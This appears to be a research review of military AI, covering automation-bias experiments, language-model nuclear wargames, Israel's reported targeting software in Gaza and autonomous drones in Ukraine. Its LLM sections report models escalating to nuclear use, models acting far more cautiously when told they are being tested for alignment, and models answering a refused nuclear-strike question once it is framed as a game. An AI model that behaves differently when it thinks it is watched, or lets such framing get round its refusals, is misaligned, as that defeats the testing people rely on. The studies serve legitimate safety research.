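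Another reply is that critics should compare targeting software with people rather than with a perfect standard. If the 84 per cent figure for analysts is roughly right, they got about one object in six wrong. Tired analysts overlook things, and American forces have made terrible mistakes without AI. Some of Maven's founders hoped that better identification would save civilians. Even a program that made frequent mistakes could be an improvement if it made fewer than the people it helped.

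Comparing software with human analysts is the right test, but the public evidence does not support the claim that software does better. In the one reported comparison, human analysts outperformed Maven. Newer software may well outperform analysts, and a person working with a program might do better than either alone, but nobody has published results for either case.

A lower error rate per target would not guarantee fewer errors either. Suppose analysts approve 1,000 targets and 10 per cent, or 100, are wrong. If software halves the error rate but the army approves 5,000 targets, 250 are wrong. Whether the software protects civilians therefore depends partly on how many more targets commanders approve and how often its users notice its mistakes.

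## Experiments on people given machine advice and on language models in simulated crises

Nearly all rules for decision aids assume that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they take it. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Both errors can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated identification system, and crews' habit of relying on its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had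 correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Other experiments have language models advise or lead states in a simulated crisis, without human participants. These test the quality of the advice, whereas the experiments on people test how they respond to it.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an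 AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they followed the AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, experience and familiarity. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, rising to a peak of 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and falling to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, novices distrust the AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to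 doubt it.

The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because the study counted every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, so the figure for experts is based on few people. The researchers measured participants' existing knowledge instead of assigning some of them to training, so a course on AI might not change behaviour in the way the curve suggests.

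### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but these rounds include ones in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

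The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, and concludes that people disregard good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because it seems to count participants as rejecting the AI's advice when their first answer already matched it. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. Their total of 1,592 rounds for the public is also close to 1,560, the number of easier rounds in which an AI would have given any advice (702 people, five rounds each, in four of the nine conditions).

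The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The cadets correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and knew more about AI. But neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the data do not show that West Point's AI teaching explains the result. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed it.

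Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and they treated AI and human advisers almost the same. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such descriptions are reliable. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other one. An officer who relies on such a description needs someone else to make sure it is true, which is partly the job of the Pentagon testing office whose staff Hegseth cut by half.

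### Advice that is hard to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. In the first experiment, 135 people on a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

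When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. They did this even though the robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had the same influence whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen. People who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often.

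The opportunity to check the advice probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, though their advisers and participants also differed. A cadet could look at the wing again, but a participant in Holbrook's drone task had only the memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. An analyst watching live footage of a suspected command post can also look again. An analyst who sees only the program's database entry and must approve it in seconds, as some disputed reports from Gaza describe, is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

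Relying more on machine advice under time pressure is not always harmful. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. They followed it most, and it improved their accuracy most, when they had the least time. Rushed participants were not significantly more likely to accept its errors, although the system made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. At every speed, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone. This is a problem for rules that treat human approval as a safeguard in itself, because people can also overrule a machine when it is right.

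Fatigue is also common in war. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* describes an experiment in which participants looked for undersea threats while software pointed out possible targets. They relied on the software to a reasonable degree, but it did not improve their detection when they were alert. They were more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. A confident analyst has less reason to ask for a second opinion, so a headquarters could have trouble noticing these false alarms.

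There is less evidence on advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the advice in it only identified which side an aircraft belonged to. A language model can also give a fluent argument for its answer, which officers might find harder to resist.

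### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys of serving officers are closer to the right population but measure opinions instead of behaviour. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features the researcher varies to measure how much each one matters. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, it varied nine features, covering how forces use a system, with what results and under what oversight.

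Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions if its purpose was non-lethal, it was precise and people kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success, and international oversight increased their trust. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy.

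These answers contradict the idea that soldiers defer to any machine, and they give some support to officials who think that clear rules speed adoption. They do not show how the same officers would act, because someone who favours human control on a questionnaire may still approve a bad recommendation late in a long shift.

### Which remedies worked

People in the drone task deferred despite warnings, although Holbrook and colleagues did not run a version without warnings, so they may have helped a little. Information about how well an adviser had been tested changed cadets' behaviour but had no significant effect on the matched public. Practice looks more promising. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. But everyone received the same practice,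 so the difference may reflect skilled people needing less help.

Kahn and colleagues also summarise a review of earlier research, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can ones that are hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing an analyst the label "launcher: matching shape and location" may therefore do less good than having the analyst identify the object before seeing the program's answer.

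Better software can weaken human checking. An earlier review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, a program might make 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, of which reviewers catch 60 and miss 40. If a new version makes only 50 mistakes, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch just 10, they still miss 40. An army that measured only the program's accuracy would wrongly conclude that half as many mistakes were getting through.

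### Early wargames with language models

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let five language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, run imaginary countries in a crisis, with no human players. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models (2025)*, the models responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All five escalated at first, without a predictable pattern, and the worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* reports that violent and nuclear actions were rare, and that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

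In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. Companies have since replaced the models used in both of these studies, and most of the newer experiments don't include experts for comparison.

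### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulated crises between two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash leading each side. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

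The models chose from 30 actions, described in words. Payne scored surrender below 0, a return to the starting position at 0, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each of three levels of escalation (a game against itself counts as two).

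| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. Payne's game had an accident rule, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because this rule escalated a lesser attack or threat. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

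No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game to the other models, and its escalation typically peaked at 175, a level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, its typical peak was 900, and it won six of eight games. In one of these, it behaved with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini came to expect that to continue. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned that into all-out war. A model that looks cautious in a test without time limits may therefore behave differently in an urgent crisis.

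But the game encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that acted more violently gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding usually meant losing territory, so the rules partly explain the absence of concessions. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

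The rules do not fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in several games while losing territory. When it played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But no people played the game, and students or officers facing the same rules, with no real cities at stake, might also have used nuclear weapons often.

### A larger test with milder results

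In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) from CSIS and the contractor Scale AI tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model played the adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five responses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

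Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, so it is unclear whether experts would have made such threats more or less often.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Their results differ partly because one counted answers to single questions and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include at least one use. The rules, the rivalry and the tendency of one attack to provoke another presumably explain the rest of the gap up to 95 per cent. The danger of a long crisis may be higher than the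 single-question results indicate and lower than Payne's.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two planners who asked the same question could therefore get different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

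Which state the models advised affected their answers more than how the scenario was worded. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference could reflect a bias or a realistic view of national strategies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for only three models, by at most about 8 percentage points.

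The multiple-choice format ruled out actions such as sending the enemy a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation, often to propose diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser could make such suggestions without being given that option, which is another reason not to read these percentages as forecasts.

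### One sentence or another language

Some changes of wording have much larger effects. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score went down.

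The sentence also changed what influenced the answers. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian casualties mattered most for 12 once it was added. The shift came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support; they did not clearly give more weight to civilians in general. If a model recognises an official safety test, its caution there may not carry over to a headquarters where nobody mentions testing. Chupilkin stresses that the result does not prove deception, and the scenarios were deliberately artificial.

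The language of the prompt can also change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models decided whether a nuclear-armed state should launch against a rival that could not retaliate, and only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the strike as a move in an academic game.

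That detail casts doubt on both the safeguards and the experiments. If a model refuses a question but answers it as part of a game, its refusal offers little protection against a determined user, and its choices in the game may not show what it would advise in a real situation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)*, which describes another language-model wargame, makes the related point that abstract simulations can leave less room for moral judgment than realistic ones.

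### What the experiments would mean for rules

If staff in a headquarters behaved like Holbrook's participants, a rule that required only human approval would do little to protect civilians. Reviewers would also need independent evidence and time to examine it. Armed forces could test whether reviewers with both catch mistakes by secretly adding known errors to the recommendations in an exercise. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50, their approval would be a useful safeguard. If they caught 10, the commander would know to slow down or change the procedure. In both cases, the reviewers would have complied with a rule that a person must approve each target. The exercise should also include correct recommendations that look doubtful, to show whether reviewers reject good advice.

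The findings support testing each new version of a language model repeatedly, with reworded prompts, deadlines and no hint that a test is under way. Hegseth's target of deploying models within 30 days of release leaves little time for this, though computers can run much of it automatically. The Senate's proposed ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions would not cover a model's advice.

There are good reasons to doubt that military crews would do as badly in the field. Trained crews know their equipment, work in teams and answer for their mistakes. The cadets had only part of that preparation and still did better than the public. Experienced crews may also have learned when their particular system fails, which nobody could learn in ten rounds. But the experiments lasted only minutes, and none exposed participants to weeks of night shifts, pressure from superiors or a program that had been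 right a thousand times in a row.

The simulations are also further from current practice than the experiments on people. Armed forces are more likely to ask a model to summarise intelligence or compare plans than to let it run a war, and its answers would depend on the documents, instructions and tools they gave it. The developers of the three models Payne tested now have newer, more capable ones, which may be more restrained or better at recognising a test.

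These studies also examine how people respond to machine advice separately from how models behave in a crisis. Holbrook's participants followed a robot that gave random advice, while Payne's models had no human superior who could overrule them. To learn whether a model's aggressive advice would lead officers to escalate, researchers would have to put officers through the same crisis with and without a model and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models interact in more realistic settings, and for experts to answer the team's own scenarios, as a human baseline.

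## Observed use in Gaza and Ukraine

The wars in Gaza and Ukraine show how military AI is used against real targets and under prolonged strain, conditions that experiments leave out. But the wars were not designed as tests, and the people who know most have reasons to stay silent or mislead. Gaza offers more evidence on decision aids, because Israeli officers reportedly used software to propose targets and then approved the strikes themselves. Most public knowledge of that software comes from anonymous soldiers. Ukraine offers more evidence on autonomy in the weapon itself, because jamming keeps cutting drones off from their pilots. Physical evidence is also available there, since Ukrainian specialists can take apart crashed Russian drones.

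### What the Israeli programs reportedly do

The Israeli military reportedly uses a program called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings as targets and one called Lavender to propose people. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when a person on Lavender's list returns home, as The Conversation explains. The main account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They described roughly this sequence:

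1. Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. At its longest, the list held about 37,000 people.
3. An officer reviews the name, in one source's case for about 20 seconds, mainly to make sure that the person is a man.
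4. Tracking software signals that the person has entered the family home.
5. Another program estimates how many civilians are in the house, and officers compare the estimate with a limit, reportedly 15 or 20 for a junior fighter.
6. Aircraft bomb the house, sometimes without anyone checking that the target is still there.

The 20-second figure was one officer's account of a personal habit, so it is not an average for the army. If everyone on a list of 37,000 had received 20 seconds, one officer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, compared with 7,400 hours at 12 minutes each. The check was also weak because it would catch a woman whom the program had listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name.

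The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. According to Abraham, this figure came from a manual check of several hundred listed people about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved wide use of the list. Because the check covered only listed people, the figure is the share of them who were wrongly flagged. If the rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. But the checkers could compare the list only with the army's own intelligence, and the rate would probably have risen whenever officers lowered the score needed to be listed.

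### Soldiers' accounts and the military's reply

In September 2026 the same journalist and Rachel Szor released the documentary *‘NAZA’*, named after the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film is weaker corroboration than the increase from six sources to 24 suggests, because some of the soldiers had already supplied material for +972's earlier reports and Abraham worked on both. The soldiers feared retaliation and spoke only on condition of anonymity. Their fear was reasonable, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered their investigation and prosecution in October, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA*.

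The Israeli military (IDF) replied on 11 September that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Two weeks later a military official argued that they had all worked in the first of seven targeting stages and had no access to the others (i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026)). These replies are hard to reconcile, unless the official was only assuming that the testimony was genuine. The second objection is more serious, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know what colleagues check afterwards. But it does not fit at least one witness, an officer who told Abraham and Szor about personally clearing the bombing of homes in hundreds of cases while aware that families were inside.

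The table lists the soldiers' claims from 2024 and 2026 alongside the military's answers. Most of the answers come from a seven-point rebuttal reproduced in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026).

| Subject | What soldiers reported | What the military replied |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | It marked people as targets, and officers could adopt its list without examining the underlying intelligence | It is a database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets |
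| Human review | Often a "rubber stamp" | Only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, and commanders decide on strikes |
| Civilian limits | Up to 20 deaths for a junior fighter and 200 for a senior commander | Binding directives never gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number |
| After the strike | The army ignored the results | The army assesses results and has reviewed hundreds of incidents |

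The military's replies largely describe its directives, while the soldiers mostly describe what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules, or if they complied only nominally by glancing at each name. According to the AI Incident Database, the military said in 2024 that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, but that requirement does not set a minimum time or call for a second source of evidence.

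The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used an AI system to identify terrorist operatives (IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*). It now agrees that Lavender exists and helps analysts. The remaining factual questions are whether the program scores people and whether a high score was ever enough to put someone on a strike list. The military could answer both by showing the software and its logs to an independent investigator, without making them public.

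There is better independent evidence on the limits for civilian deaths. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an Israeli order had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The order was issued on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel. The newspaper, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, also reported that commanders tightened the limits from November. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said that its forces had followed the law. Its 2026 denial that authorisation was automatic is compatible with the order, which let officers decide whether to risk those lives.

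Both sides agree that the military estimated civilian harm before strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues that this is a legal safeguard rather than evidence of intent to kill civilians, and notes that +972's own 2024 report described strikes as conditional on such an estimate. Software might, for example, show that a bomb from the east would hit a neighbouring house, while one from the west would hit an empty yard. That is a fair defence of making estimates, but their value depends on their accuracy and on how much expected civilian harm officers will accept. +972's sources said the household counts were often wrong.

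Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the military mistakenly exposed in the source code of its evacuation website, where the organisation found it in May 2024. The data apparently came from systems for tracking residents' movements and projecting civilian harm, and included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. It supports the claim that the military used software to estimate who was where, but does not show how Lavender worked.

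### Thousands of separate approvals

*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI ended a shortage of targets. According to an Israeli newspaper account it cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

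These figures imply that the pace fell from about 750 targets a day in the first two days to about 410 a day over the next 33. Software may have kept it from falling further once officers used up the targets they had prepared before the war. But the army could also have found more targets by adding analysts or by deciding that junior fighters were worth bombing at home, and the totals do not show how much each of these contributed. The claim that Israel could not have bombed on this scale without AI is therefore plausible but unproven.

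Ben Daniel's legal argument is stronger. The law of armed conflict applies the proportionality test to each attack separately, so officers can judge each of several thousand strikes proportionate without anyone assessing the total harm. If 1,000 strikes are each expected to kill five civilians, the officers have accepted 5,000 expected deaths, though no single approval covered more than five. A defender of the strikes could reply that an enemy with tens of thousands of fighters presents many lawful targets, and that carrying out many lawful attacks does not make them unlawful.

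That reply assumes the people on the list were fighters. If one in ten was not, in one case in ten the officer weighed civilian deaths against a military advantage that did not exist. More accurate software estimates of how many people were in the house would not correct this mistake.

By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the war, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. No public count exists of how many people died in strikes that Lavender or the Gospel proposed, or of how many proposals officers rejected. Without those numbers, nobody outside the military can calculate whether strikes proposed by the software killed more civilians than strikes planned without it.

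Customary law and the army's own directives governed this use of AI throughout. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in violation of humanitarian law. If the testimony reported by +972 is accurate, it is hard to see how a 20-second check of someone's sex could satisfy the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, especially when the target was asleep at home and posed no immediate threat. Gaza is also an unusual example of rules and technology moving at different speeds, because the army reportedly loosened its rules by an order on 7 October, the first day of the war, instead of waiting for them to catch up with its software.

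### Microsoft and other suppliers

American companies supplied some of the Israeli military's computing. According to AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the military's use of commercial AI products rose almost 200-fold after the Hamas attack. The military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe, translate and process intercepted communications, which analysts could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. A translation tool sold for general use can thus contribute to a strike, and its translation errors may enter the targeting software as fact.

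In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

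Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared, much less time than any government has taken to agree a rule on military AI. But the restriction applied only to surveillance by one unit and did not cover targeting. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes. Within days of the article, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian text on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

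Microsoft also depended on outsiders to learn what its customer was doing. Because the company promises customers privacy, its reviewers examined its own accounts, emails and internal documents rather than the ministry's files. Smith thanked The Guardian for reporting based partly on information that Microsoft could not access. A supplier in that position can enforce its terms after someone exposes a breach, but may be unable to discover one itself.

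### Jamming and last-stage guidance in Ukraine

Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The figure covers all strike drones, most of them remotely piloted, so it does not measure how much either army uses AI. It also does not include how many of those missions hit a target.

A piloted drone needs a continuous radio link. The enemy can jam it, and hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block it, often when the drone descends towards its target. One remedy is to connect the drone to its pilot by a long optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre, but its weight means the drone can carry less explosive. The other remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

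Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, shows how such last-stage guidance works. The pilot flies it towards a target, such as a tank, and marks the target on the video screen. A computer on the drone then looks for the same high-contrast, moving shape in each image and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link to the pilot fails, the drone continues. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would cover the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the software does not recognise the tank as a tank. The drone might therefore follow a bus that passed in front of the tank.

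A Molniya used this way is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person selected the individual target. The pilot may be unable to cancel the attack in the final seconds, as with many guided missiles. The drone would become an autonomous weapon if engineers programmed it to look for another vehicle after losing the first, because it would then be selecting its own target.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A unit that needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need only one or two. These are round estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and pilots may save the better drones for targets in the open, which are easier to hit anyway. The hits could also include accurate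 strikes on the wrong vehicle.

Russia has put this guidance into mass production, which is good reason to believe that the gain is large, even if the exact figure is doubtful. CSIS reports that all mass-produced Molniya drones now carry basic AI functions. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garage workshops, and the first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, compared with 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs about $50,000. The first Molniyas cost about $300. Russia went from improvised drones to thousands of launches a month in 16 months, while the Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered hundreds of drones in two years.

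Jamming gives each side a reason to adopt autonomous guidance even if the other side never does. The security dilemma is therefore a poor explanation for this kind of autonomy, because the needs of a current war are enough to explain its adoption.

Manufacturers' claims still need checking against wreckage and footage. The Lancet's maker said the weapon had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that the Lancet might be guiding itself at the end of its flight. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike told CSIS that the Lancet's movements looked more like a human was piloting it. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

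### Delta

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones of about 400 types each month and coordinates them with software called Delta. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas and added functions as troops asked for them. It now combines information from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. It also shows live video with AI analysis, helps troops tell friend from foe and keeps drones out of one another's way.

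If a reconnaissance drone spots a missile launcher, Delta can mark it on a map shared with other units, and a nearby unit can send a strike drone. Soldiers still choose and attack the target, so Delta is a decision aid, like the American Maven system. However, CSIS had this kind of software in mind when it proposed a wider definition of autonomous weapons.

Delta could contribute to a mistaken attack without any autonomy. A soldier might mark a farmhouse in Delta as an enemy position, the enemy might leave, and a pilot relying on the old mark might attack after the family who lived there had returned. Delta lets more units act on the mark, but it could also let someone correct it for all of them at once. Delta's popularity with troops is evidence that it is useful, but doesn't show that it protects civilians, and there is no public error rate.

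### Does Russia's V2U choose its own targets?

*Defining Autonomy* states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These statements seem to conflict, partly because of how the terms are defined. In the paper, end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives a goal and then plans its own route, finds and identifies the target, and decides how to strike it. A drone could fall short of that and still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires only that it select and engage a target. The remaining question is whether the V2U, a Russian attack drone, meets the Pentagon's definition.

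Ukraine's military intelligence service took apart a V2U, a Russian strike drone, and published its findings in June 2025, when Russia was using the drone in the Sumy sector (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia’s new V2U strike drone*, 2025). The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact processor that can run image-recognition software. It also had a single satellite-navigation module and a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and it apparently navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain (Militarnyi, *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*). According to C-UAS Hub, a pilot could fly it over the mobile network, so this version did not have to choose its own targets.

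CSIS reports that wrecked drones from June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. No pilot could have picked a target for the later ones during the flight. This is the best physical evidence that Russia has fielded an autonomous weapon, and it is much harder to fake than a marketing claim.

To show that the V2U drone selects targets, investigators need evidence of its behaviour or its code. The missing modem is not enough, because Russian soldiers could have loaded the location of a particular depot before launch, in which case a person selected the target, as with a cruise missile. The powerful processor is not enough either, because the drone also needs one to match the terrain below with stored pictures.

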